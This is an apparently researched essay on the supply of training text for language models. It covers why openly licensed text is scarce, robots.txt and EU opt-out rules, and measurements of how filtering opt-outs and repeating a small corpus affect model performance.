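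A low figure at this stage is also weak evidence that the licences are correct, because the filter checks only the licence recorded for each document and passes a false CC BY label. Gienapp and colleagues did not audit the labels independently. They acknowledge the risk of errors but consider it acceptable because open German text is scarce and most of their providers are established institutions. YouTube Commons nevertheless supplies 14.5 billion tokens, which is 9% of the corpus and nearly three quarters of its web section.

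Readers could compare licence losses across corpora if developers published the size of each archive before selection and the number of items they rejected because of the licence. The GitHub figures come close, but they count repositories and don't show how many threads were lost to the licence rule alone.

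## Why openly licensed text is scarce

Openly licensed text is scarce for four main reasons. Most authors never release their writing under a licence, and many of the rest forbid commercial use or adaptation. A lot of open text sits in PDFs and library databases that web crawlers miss. Copyright lasts so long that most public domain books are old. Developers can collect the text that crawlers miss in other ways, but the other three causes depend on authors, publishers and legislators.

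### Text that is free to read but not to reuse

Anyone can read the papers on arXiv, but authors rarely choose an open licence for them. Of 2,538,935 papers, 321,336 have one, or about one in eight. For the rest, Kandpal and colleagues could take only the abstract, which averages about one kilobyte, compared with 65 kilobytes for a full paper.

Many of the remaining authors chose arXiv's own licence, which lets the site distribute a paper but gives readers no right to reuse it. Others chose a Creative Commons licence with an NC or ND condition. The share of openly licensed papers may be higher among recent papers, because arXiv is 11 years older than the first Creative Commons licences.

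Many journal articles are also free to read but carry no licence. Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, classified 124 million journal articles published from 1945 to 2025. About 30% were open access, and publishers let people read another 10%, or some 12 million articles, on their websites without granting any licence. Among the open-access articles, 47% of those from 2000 and 11% of those from 2025 had no recorded licence.

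Open licences are rare on ordinary web pages. Searches of Common Crawl find a Creative Commons licence of any kind on only about 1% of English pages. To license a page openly, its author has to know about licences, pick one and add it.

### Licences that are not open

Authors who do choose a licence often choose one with an NC or ND condition. According to Hook, such licences have covered about a third of open-access articles in every year since 1990. In C4Corpus, they covered 37% of the English pages with a Creative Commons licence. The 2014 breakdown in Creative Commons' *State of the Commons* puts the figure at 44% of all licensed works, including photographs and music. The most restrictive licence, BY-NC-ND, alone accounted for 22%, more than CC BY.

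These three counts cover different material and use different methods, so it seems safe to say that a third or more of Creative Commons text is not openly licensed.

The CC BY share of open-access journal articles grew from 21% in 2000 to 47% in 2025, while the NC and ND share stayed roughly level. Most of the growth therefore seems to have replaced missing licences rather than restrictive ones. Some of the records behind these figures are wrong. For example, Hook found that a database lists eight articles in a 2005 issue of *New Journal of Physics* as CC BY, although their PDFs carry the publisher's copyright line and no licence statement.

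### Counts of Creative Commons pages

Nobody has to register a Creative Commons licence, so there is no central list of licensed works. Creative Commons has relied on search engines and large platforms to count them. For 2014, Google counted the pages in its cache that linked to a licence, and Creative Commons added figures from several large sites missing from Google's data. Creative Commons' *State of the Commons* for 2017 gives a later total. Its *Data Science Discovery* describes how students at the University of California, Berkeley, rebuilt the method in 2022 using Google's programmable search service.

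| Year | Total | What the total covers | Share under open licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 882 million | Works of all kinds | 56% |
| 2017 | 1.4 billion | Works of all kinds | Not given |
| 2022 | 2.7 billion | Web pages in Google's index | 45% |

These totals are a poor guide to the amount of text, because a photograph with a one-line caption counts as one work, just as a textbook does. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, examined an intermediate count of 1.1 billion works and found that 391 million were photographs or other images. Of these, 356 million came from the photo site Flickr, and almost three quarters of those were not under open licences.

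Some pages link to a licence but aren't licensed, which also affects these totals. Creative Commons argued in 2014 that licensed pages with no link far outnumbered these misleading ones, so it treated its total as a minimum. A researcher who had studied German blogs disagreed in a comment on *Measuring the size and state of the commons*, an excerpt from the report on Opensource.com. The researcher had checked pages with licence links by hand and found that only 70% were licensed. The total could still be too low, because nobody has counted the licensed pages without links.

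Search tools add errors of their own. The Berkeley students found that Google's service searched only part of its index, and that they had at first used search commands Google no longer supported. YouTube capped the totals it reported. Flickr returned only the first 4,000 photographs for each licence, which made the students' counts wrong by a factor of hundreds. They corrected some of these problems, but the results still look odd. BY-ND was one of the two most common licences in their 2022 count of web pages, yet it had covered only 2% of works in 2014. The difference is more likely due to a change in method than to millions of authors switching licences.

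### The open data paradox

Langlais and colleagues call it the "open data paradox" that major sources of open content are hard to find online and even harder to find in leading pretraining corpora. Their main evidence is that Common Corpus shares fewer than 2% of pages with FineWeb's leading domains.

The overlap is low partly because Common Corpus has no general web crawl. The comparison also leaves out FineWeb's smaller domains, and it can't show how much open text remains uncollected.

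Web crawlers can miss openly licensed text from public institutions because they follow links and mostly keep ordinary web pages, while these institutions often publish PDFs, put documents behind a search form or release a whole collection as one large download. Common Corpus includes text from 1.36 million PDFs published by the French financial regulator and the World Trade Organization, and from about two million books in the Internet Archive.

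Dutch is the clearest example of how much text crawlers miss. Van Oort and colleagues obtained 14.1 billion tokens from municipal council documents, about 350 times as many as from the Dutch web pages whose licences they had checked. Common Corpus has only about eight billion Dutch tokens in total.

### Why public domain books are old

The newest American books to enter the public domain in 2026 date from 1930. Where copyright runs for 70 years after the author's death, the wait can be longer. If a 40-year-old publishes a novel in 2026 and lives to 80, its copyright will last until the end of 2136.

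Developers who rely on expired copyright therefore get a lot of old text. Van Oort and colleagues report that most of the Dutch text in Common Corpus is about 140 years old, and that the archive material they collected themselves is at least a century old. About three quarters of the English tokens in their corpus come from collections of public domain books, newspapers and similar texts.

Langlais and colleagues value old text for its range of styles and point out that creative writing is scarce in web corpora. But they had to build a classifier to remove passages with offensive views that were common when the texts were written. A model also can't learn about antibiotics or the internet from text written in 1900.

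Government documents are the main exception, because many are in the public domain as soon as they are published. This is why patents, court rulings and official reports make up so much of the recent public domain text.

### Missing subjects

These causes leave a corpus with plenty of official and academic writing and little about everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues list personal blogs, hobbies, sports and tutorials among the Common Pile's gaps, which also affect benchmark scores.

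Recent news is even scarcer. The Common Pile's dedicated news collection is 0.3 GB after cleaning, less than 0.02% of the corpus, and comes from 20 outlets, including Global Voices, Meduza and the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. Most newspapers sell their articles or the advertising around them, so they have little reason to let competitors republish the text.

Developers can get news by paying or negotiating for it. For the GPT-NL model, van Oort and colleagues added about 25 billion Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners, partly because their open corpus had little recent information about the world, but they can't release the added text. Councils, courts, parliament and other public bodies supplied about 23 billion of the 36 billion Dutch tokens in the open corpus.

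Everyday conversation is missing too. The Common Pile's discussions come from Stack Exchange, GitHub and the Ubuntu operating system's chat channels. People there mostly ask for help or discuss software. Video transcripts, which include some personal video diaries, are closer to ordinary speech but make up only 1% of the cleaned corpus. Some of this gap is deliberate. Van Oort and colleagues prefer moderated sources to sites like Reddit because they want less offensive text.

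Even the academic text covers fields unevenly. Medicine accounts for 39% of the papers in peS2o, the Common Pile's largest scholarly source, while history, philosophy and art together account for at most 1.5%.

### Missing languages

The shortage of openly licensed text is worst for languages spoken mainly outside Europe and the Americas. In Common Corpus, Estonian has 4.4 billion tokens for about a million speakers, while Hindi has less than a ninth as much text for hundreds of millions of speakers. Vietnamese has 0.6 billion tokens and Korean 0.7 billion. Bengali, Urdu and Swahili are not among the top 50 languages by token count, so each has fewer than 350 million tokens.

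Estonian does so well partly because the European Union publishes its laws in all 24 official languages. Langlais and colleagues also took books and newspapers only from institutions in the United States and the EU, so some of the missing Hindi or Bengali text may be open but uncollected. Licensing habits probably contribute too, since Creative Commons found in 2022 that licensed pages were concentrated in Western Europe and the Americas, with far fewer in Asia and Africa.

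Openly licensed text can be scarce even in a wealthy country's language, such as Dutch. Van Oort and colleagues added German and Danish text to their corpus because they could not find enough in Dutch. They also generated 7.5 billion of their 36 billion Dutch tokens, mostly by translating video transcripts.

### Growth and closing sources

The supply of open text is growing. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile, or 3.8 terabytes, dates from 2020 or later. They left court decisions, old books and a few other sources without reliable dates out of the estimate, but these are only about 4% of the raw corpus. A bigger problem is that the estimate may reflect growth in software more than in prose, because 63% of the raw corpus is code, most of which they later discarded.

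Research papers give better evidence about prose. Hook found that 11% of all journal articles published in 2000 are now open access, and 21% of those are licensed CC BY. For 2025 the figures are 61% and 47%, so CC BY articles rose from about 2% of a year's output to 29%.

It is less clear that people are openly licensing more of their ordinary web pages. The Creative Commons totals rose, but the average number of openly licensed English pages per Common Crawl snapshot fell between 2014 and 2024. Recent text may also include writing by language models, which is hard to detect.

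Some sources have become harder to collect. Until July 2024, Stack Exchange regularly uploaded copies of all its questions and answers to the Internet Archive. Now a logged-in user has to download each site separately. The new files omit many questions that are still online, and sites that have shut down offer no download at all. Kandpal and colleagues worked around this by combining copies that volunteers uploaded in December 2024 with the last official ones. Stack Exchange makes up 5% of the cleaned Common Pile.

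The change restricts access to the text, but the text is still under CC BY-SA, so anyone who has a copy may share it. The damage will grow as the last complete copies get older. Langlais and colleagues report that other projects devoted to sharing knowledge have also restricted access because of heavy pressure from AI crawlers. Blocking crawlers can therefore reduce the supply of openly licensed text.

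### Unlicensed text and undiscovered text

Better searching can add open text that nobody has found, but it can't make unlicensed text open. The two call for different remedies:

| Text | Open? | What would make it usable |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in eight arXiv papers | No | The author chooses an open licence |
| A blog under CC BY-NC | No | The author drops the NC condition |
| A novel from 2010 | No | Its copyright expires, or the owner licenses it |
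| An American book from 1950 whose copyright nobody renewed | Yes | Someone matches it to the renewal records |
| Council minutes in a public database | Usually | A developer collects them from the archive |
| A small blog under CC BY | Yes | Someone checks the site |
| A web page under a less common open licence | Yes | Software learns to recognise the licence |

The last row covers text outside the scope of the largest search. Baack and colleagues explain that people describe licences other than Creative Commons in too many different ways for software to detect them all.

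If the 2.7 billion pages in the 2022 count were as long as the documents in C5, the collection of Creative Commons pages from Common Crawl, they would average about 1,000 tokens and hold roughly 2.7 trillion in total. The 45% under open licences would hold 1.2 trillion, which is 8% of the size of FineWeb. The true figure could be much lower, since many of the pages are duplicates or contain little besides a photograph, or higher if Google missed a lot of licensed pages. But it would have to be more than ten times as large to match FineWeb, so missing permission probably explains much more of the shortage on the web than poor searching does.

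Nobody has made a comparable estimate for archives. The Dutch council documents suggest that developers will find more open text in archives than by searching Common Crawl further, especially in languages whose libraries and governments they have not yet approached.

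## Removing only the sites that object

Developers who need more text than open licences provide can instead keep every page whose owner has not opted out. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) filtered the training text of a Swiss language model to remove sites that blocked AI crawlers, and kept about 92% of the English tokens. By contrast, only about one Common Crawl page in 400 is a usable English page with an open licence marker. But the permission is much weaker, since most of the remaining owners have never stated a view on AI training.

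### How site owners opt out

The most common method is robots.txt, a text file at a website's root address that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. For example, the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site, and an asterisk in place of "GPTBot" applies the rule to every crawler. The file can't stop a crawler, but the major search engines and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follow it.

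The robots.txt convention, which dates from the mid-1990s, lets owners choose who may crawl a site but not what crawlers may do with the text. An owner who objects to AI training has to list every AI company's crawler by name and keep the list up to date. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found that owners often get this wrong. Of the websites they examined, 4.5% blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

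Newer signals let owners object to a purpose instead of a company. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, describes two of them. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets owners use a file, a page header or a tag to reserve their rights over text and data mining. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare launched in 2025, lets owners refuse AI training by adding "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to the site's robots.txt file. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), this line can set separate permissions for search, AI input and AI training.

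Owners can also object in their terms of service, where they can make finer distinctions, such as allowing academic use but not commercial use. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore these terms, though the terms may give owners grounds to sue.

### The European rule

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives these signals legal weight. It permits text and data mining of any content the developer can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". A developer relying on Article 4 would need permission to mine a blog with such a reservation.

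The EU's AI Act builds on this rule by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations (Article 53(1)(c)). Providers must also publish a summary of their training content using an official template. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025. Under a voluntary code of practice published the month before, providers' crawlers should follow robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable signals.

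It is hard to be sure of finding every valid reservation. Van Oort and colleagues point out that Article 4 does not limit owners to robots.txt, and that no available crawling tool can recognise every machine-readable opt-out with an acceptable error rate. They concluded that relying on CCBot's obedience to robots.txt might not be enough, which is one reason they took only licensed pages from Common Crawl for the Dutch GPT-NL corpus.

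CCBot also follows the robots.txt file it finds on the day of the crawl, so a site that blocked it in 2024 may still have a decade of pages in the archive. In a submission to a British government consultation, Common Crawl (2024) argued that developers who train on the archive should apply opt-outs. It also objected to having to search terms of service for "arbitrary declarations of opt-outs".

### How much of the web has opted out

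Longpre and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of opt-outs, covering about 14,000 domains behind the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three. For each site, they collected monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service since January 2016 from the Internet Archive.

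"Consent in Crisis: The Rapid Decline of the AI Data Commons" counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred at least one crawler run by any of five AI developers, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. The restricted share of tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. For the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Much of the rise came just after OpenAI and Google announced crawler names that site owners could block.

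| Measure (April 2024) | Whole corpus or random sample | Largest 2,000 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in C4 restricted by robots.txt | About 5% | About 28% |
| Domains with a restrictive robots.txt | 3.4% | 26.5% |
| Domains with terms that restrict crawling or AI | 15.7% | 51.2% |

Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of all tokens in C4. This estimate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because a small random sample of sites represents most of the corpus.

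The robots.txt figures count a site as restricted if it blocks any one of the organisations. In the largest C4 domains, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. A developer that obeyed only the instructions addressed to its own crawler could therefore have kept much more of this text.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2–4% of the three corpora by April 2025. Later measurements cover different sets of sites, so they can't properly test this forecast. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a study of popular sites in which AI-related instructions surged at first, then grew more slowly. Lawenda cites a 2025 finding by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot.

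Ordinary sites opt out much less often. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in five national domains, using lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl. The share of sites that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda also took a random sample from the registry of Slovak domains and found that 4.3% had opted out. Counts based on Common Crawl understate how many sites object, because sites that block CCBot drop out of its archive. Compared with the registry sample, the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

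Lawenda found opt-outs in the terms pages of fewer than 0.1% of sites, while Longpre and colleagues report 45% for C4. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Lawenda counted sites whose terms specifically reserve text and data mining or AI training, while Longpre and colleagues included any ban on crawling and weighted sites by their amount of text.

### The data compliance gap

Removing a small share of the text could still harm a model if that text were unusually good. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in benchmark performance between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on that corpus without the sites that opted out. The gap can vary with the subject of the test, the size of the model and the amount of training.

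Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked all crawlers or those of at least one of 11 listed organisations. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents mainly published news, science or health information, but the overall mix of topics barely changed. The shares of news articles and of science and technology content fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose.

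Fan and colleagues measured the gap in two ways, both using 1.5-billion-parameter models. For the direct measurement, they trained two models from scratch, one on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus and the other on 100 billion tokens of the filtered corpus. Across ten general benchmarks, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5% and the filtered-corpus model averaged 42.8%.

The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from one benchmark, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without Winogrande, the model trained on the full corpus leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. Neither difference means much, because each average comes from a single model and some of the scores are close to what guessing would give. The filtered model did noticeably worse on two parts of Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. One part covered facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other covered false statements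 written to mislead models.

Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news sites from the filtered corpus, which cut its tokens by about another 4%. The average score was 42.6%, and scores on changing facts and political claims did not fall. They think other sites supplied the same information, partly by republishing the news sites' articles.

The cheaper measurement used a model that had already trained on the filtered corpus for 90 billion or 1.6 trillion tokens. They continued its training for a further 10 billion or 100 billion tokens, either on filtered text alone or with the blocked text from one field added back. They tried this for news, medicine, and mathematics and science, and found a consistent effect only for medicine:

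| Benchmark | Total training tokens | Filtered text only | With blocked medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 100 billion | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Pinocchio (health and science facts) | 100 billion | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Pinocchio (health and science facts) | 1.7 trillion | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The gain on PubMedQA appeared only in the longer run. It is small but probably real, since the three models trained for the same length without the medical text scored between 61.2% and 61.6%. Medicine may have stood out partly because the blocked medical sites had more text to add back, about ten billion tokens compared with one billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. But across all of Pinocchio, the gap became less noticeable with longer training.

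Fan and colleagues also checked whether filtering reduced memorisation of New York Times articles. Given the opening of an article, the filtered model produced a continuation that overlapped slightly less with the original than the unfiltered model's did. It also answered 27.5% of factual questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing.

These results suggest that removing 8% of a large corpus does little harm to a small model's general abilities. They are weaker evidence about larger models, which memorise more of their training text and might lose more when it is missing. Fan and colleagues concede that their models were too small to test reasoning in mathematics and science. The results also don't show that a model would do as well on openly licensed text alone, which would mean removing nearly all of the web.

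### Applying new opt-outs to old crawls

Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and appeared in September 2025. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wanted to respect opt-outs that owners had made after Common Crawl copied their sites, so they applied current robots.txt files to old crawls:

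1. They ranked the domains in FineWeb and FineWeb2 by amount of text, and selected the top million English domains and the top million in other languages.
2. They downloaded each domain's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025, if the site was still reachable.
3. If the file blocked at least one of the AI crawlers on their list, they removed all of that domain's pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
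4. If they could not obtain a file, they kept the pages.

Under this rule, a newspaper that first blocked GPTBot in August 2023 would have ten years of earlier articles removed as well. The filter still had a modest effect overall:

| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Retention rate, by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 92% |
| FineWeb2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 96% |

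The amount of text removed depends on which crawlers' instructions the filter obeys. In a breakdown by crawler, sites that blocked GPTBot account for 82% of the removed English documents, and sites that blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, account for 64%. A developer who obeyed only the instructions for CCBot would have kept about a third of what this filter removed. The breakdown lists only 2.2 million documents, far too few to explain a loss of 0.4 trillion tokens, so it probably covers only a sample.

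Hernández-Cano and colleagues use "permissive" loosely when they say the filtering leaves only "permissive content". Most of the remaining web pages have no open licence and remain only because their owners had not blocked the listed crawlers. The filter checks only robots.txt, so it misses objections in terms of service, and it does not cover domains outside the top two million. Text from sites that have gone offline also stays in, because their owners can no longer object through robots.txt.

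In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the retroactive rule for the next models, but built them by further training the existing ones instead of starting again. A site that first blocked AI crawlers in mid-2025 could therefore keep its pages out of the new training text, but could not remove what the original models had already learned from them.

### Silence is weak evidence of consent

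An owner who has not opted out may be happy with AI training, or may never have heard of robots.txt. Lawenda's data suggest that many owners keep whatever setting their website platform gives them. On platforms that opt customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where customers have to switch it on themselves. Differences in customers' views are unlikely to be large enough to explain this gap.

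The same evidence makes objections harder to interpret. Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, so many of the owners who appear to object may not have considered the question either. Other owners object to the terms rather than to training itself. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers with licensing deals let in OpenAI's crawlers while barring others. Some blocks may have little to do with copyright. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) links the rise in blocking partly to the demands crawlers place on websites.

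Supporters of the opt-out standard can reply that it doesn't need to treat silence as consent, because Article 4 permits mining without consent and lets owners refuse. Common Crawl argues more broadly that copyright has never regulated reading, and that people should be as free to analyse a text with a machine as to read it.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) answers that copyright normally requires permission first, while an opt-out leaves it to the owner to object. The owner can't find every copy of a work or opt out of every AI system, and objecting after a model has trained on the work achieves little. Retroactive filtering partly addresses this complaint by removing late objectors' work from the data for the next model that developers train from scratch, but it doesn't help people who don't know they can object.

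### Site owners and authors

The person who controls robots.txt often does not own the text. Longpre and colleagues describe site owners as imperfect stand-ins for copyright holders, because forums and social media sites mostly publish other people's writing. A novelist whose chapter appears on a fan forum cannot control that forum's robots.txt.

Because of the mismatch, an opt-out filter can also remove openly licensed text that a licence filter would keep. Stack Exchange and BioMed Central were among the 50 sites that lost the most documents when Fan and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu. Stack Exchange's contributors license their posts under CC BY-SA, and BioMed Central publishes open-access research, much of it under CC BY.

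Developers could fix this by making an exception for openly licensed text, preferably obtained from an official archive to avoid crawling sites that object. In medicine, this might recover some of the lost performance, since journals and archives offer many openly licensed papers. Nobody has tested how much it would recover.

### Copies on other sites

Removing a newspaper's website does not remove its articles from blogs that copied them. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with pages from three of the blocked sites:

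| Source of the matching passage | Full corpus | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% of documents | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Three quarters of the New York Times matches remained, measured as a share of documents. Many of these were republished articles, but a match doesn't always mean somebody copied a blocked site. Medical Xpress itself republishes press releases from universities, and most of the Stack Exchange matches were passages that both sites had quoted from elsewhere.

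A developer could use deduplication software to remove every copy of a blocked page. This would catch more republished journalism, but it would also let one site's block remove another's text. If Medical Xpress blocked crawlers, for example, and had republished a Stanford press release, the filter could delete the copy collected from Stanford's own website. Fan and colleagues regard filtering by web address as the most practical method and accept that some copies will remain.

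As a second safeguard, Hernández-Cano and colleagues left about 2% of the tokens out of the model's prediction targets during training, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce long passages word for word. This reduces the harm from surviving copies, but the model still learns from text whose owners wanted to withhold it.

### Retention compared with a licence requirement

Opt-out filtering keeps most of the web under any reading of the rules so far. FineWeb's fully deduplicated version has about 4 trillion tokens. If it lost text at the same rate as FineWeb-Edu, about 3.7 trillion would remain, compared with about 14.5 billion in the Common Pile's openly licensed web pages.

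Obeying terms of service as well would remove far more text. If the terms restricted 45% of the text, as in C4, and robots.txt restricted a further 5%, about 2 trillion tokens would remain. That is still well over 100 times as much as the licensed web pages contain.

A developer can filter by both opt-outs and licences. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues removed sites that had opted out and excluded material under restrictive licences. The licence rule covers owners who set conditions in a licence but never blocked a crawler.

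The gap between opt-out filtering and a licence requirement could narrow if more site owners opt out, particularly if large platforms opt out for their customers. A single change to a popular platform's default settings could remove thousands of sites, even if their owners' views had not changed.

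## Stretching a small corpus by repetition, weighting and synthetic text

A developer who accepts only openly licensed text can still train on more tokens than the corpus contains. The usual methods are to repeat text, give good sources more weight than poor ones, and generate new text with another model. Kandpal and colleagues used repetition and weighting to stretch the cleaned Common Pile, which has about 460 billion tokens, into training runs of one and two trillion tokens. Repetition does very little harm for the first few passes, but it cannot bring a corpus of this size close to the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3.

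### The Comma mixture

The two models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, each have seven billion parameters. To decide how often to repeat each source, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate small model on each source that could supply 28 billion tokens in fewer than four passes. By the published sizes, 13 of the 30 sources were large enough. They gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well, up to a limit of about six passes in a run of one trillion tokens. They assumed the smaller sources were good and gave most of them six passes. MixMin, an automatic method for setting the weights, produced no better results than the weights they chose themselves.

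| Passes | Sources | Size (GB) | Training tokens (billions) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | peS2o and arXiv papers, Stack Exchange, Wikimedia wikis, web pages, GitHub discussions, textbooks and others | 490 | 735 | 73% |
| 4 | Volunteer-archived wikis | 14 | 14 | 1% |
| 2 | Code | 260 | 130 | 13% |
| 1 | PubMed Central papers, court decisions, most old books, video transcripts | 310 | 77 | 8% |
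| 0.25 | Patents, US government documents, two library collections | 768 | 48 | 5% |
| Published total | | 1,838 | 999 | 100% |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the published totals.)

The sources used for six passes make up 27% of the text but 73% of the training tokens. The academic papers in peS2o alone supply 27% of the training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality, so they reduced patents from 36% of the corpus to 4% of the training tokens.

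A run that makes only a quarter of a pass over a source skips three quarters of its text. Of the 460 billion tokens, the run therefore omits about 144 billion, mostly from patents, and draws its trillion training tokens from the roughly 316 billion unique tokens that remain.

The last 38 billion tokens of the run come from a separate mixture of 15 sources. During this "cool-down", the training updates gradually shrink to zero. The cool-down adds two passes over textbooks, open access books and news, so some text appears about eight times in total. For the two-trillion run, Kandpal and colleagues used both mixtures twice, raising the maximum to 16 passes. They concede that this is excessive and that a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would probably have produced a better model.

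The exact weights may matter less than this effort suggests. In another run of about one trillion tokens, patents made up two thirds of the first stage and roughly a quarter of the whole run. The final model and one trained with the same settings on the usual mixture had average benchmark scores within 0.3 points of each other. The last stage of the patent-heavy run concentrated on the best sources, which may have offset the early emphasis on patents.

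Developers can also weight sources by risk. For the GPT-NL model, van Oort and colleagues generally repeat a dataset fewer times if their review finds a high risk from harmful language, personal information or poor quality.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how repeating data affects performance. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

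They express the value of repeated text as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do the same job. Suppose that each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective data is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

When δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

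where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. However long the run, the effective data can never exceed U(1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique tokens.

For a run of one trillion tokens spread evenly over the Common Pile's 460 billion, R is 1,000/460 − 1, or 1.17. Then R/R* is 0.076, and 1 − exp(−0.076) is 0.0735. In billions of tokens, the effective data is 460 + 460 × 15.4 × 0.0735, or about 980. Longer runs give the following results:

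| Tokens in the run | Passes | Effective data | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.2 | 0.98 trillion | 98% |
| 2 trillion | 4.3 | 1.84 trillion | 92% |
| 15 trillion | 33 | 6.6 trillion | 44% |
| 36 trillion | 78 | 7.5 trillion | 21% |

At 36 trillion training tokens, the effective data has almost reached its ceiling of 7.5 trillion, so further training on the same text would add almost nothing. A developer would need more unique text to get more out of a run that long.

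The Comma runs did not repeat the corpus evenly, so these figures overstate their effective data. Applying the formula to each source separately and leaving out the cool-down gives about 910 billion effective tokens for the one-trillion run and 1.6 trillion for the two-trillion run. By this rough estimate, concentrating on the best sources reduced the effective data by about 7% in the shorter run, which is a small loss if the favoured text is much better than patents.

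### How far the formula can be trusted

The estimate for one trillion tokens is much more reliable than the one for 36 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula in which repeated text loses value but extra parameters do not. This version fit their results slightly less well and lowered R* from 15.4 to 2.9. With R* at 2.9, the one-trillion run is still equivalent to about 900 billion fresh tokens, but the 36-trillion run is equivalent to only 1.8 trillion.

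The formula also assumes that extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Some of the models got worse with more training, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded such outliers from the fit. They report that the formula seriously underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 passes. A 36-trillion-token run over the Common Pile would need 78 passes.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" used text from the web corpus C4, while the Common Pile consists mainly of patents, papers and code. Its experiments also always repeated the whole corpus and shuffled it after each pass. Repeating a small part many times can be worse, and the paper cites an experiment in which Hernandez and colleagues significantly harmed a model by repeating 0.1% of its training data 100 times. Comma, which was trained on the Common Pile, also repeated some sources more than others, though its heaviest repetition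 was far milder.

### What later studies changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that a few passes over the same data do little harm, but they reject a single constant for all models and corpora. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, a 2025 theoretical paper on linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model, concludes that the useful number of passes grows with dataset size. If this also holds for language models, 15.4 could be too low for 460 billion tokens, since it comes from smaller collections.

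Repeating text can also harm a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh and adds a penalty for overfitting, where a model fits its training text so closely that it predicts new text worse. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured these effects on small models, mostly with 23 to 361 million parameters. They compared each repeated run with models trained once on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. It was about

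2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. For Comma this gives about nine passes in the one-trillion run and ten or eleven in the two-trillion run. Six passes over the best sources are well within the limit, but 12 to 16 are beyond it. The comparison is approximate, because the formula describes repetition of a whole corpus.

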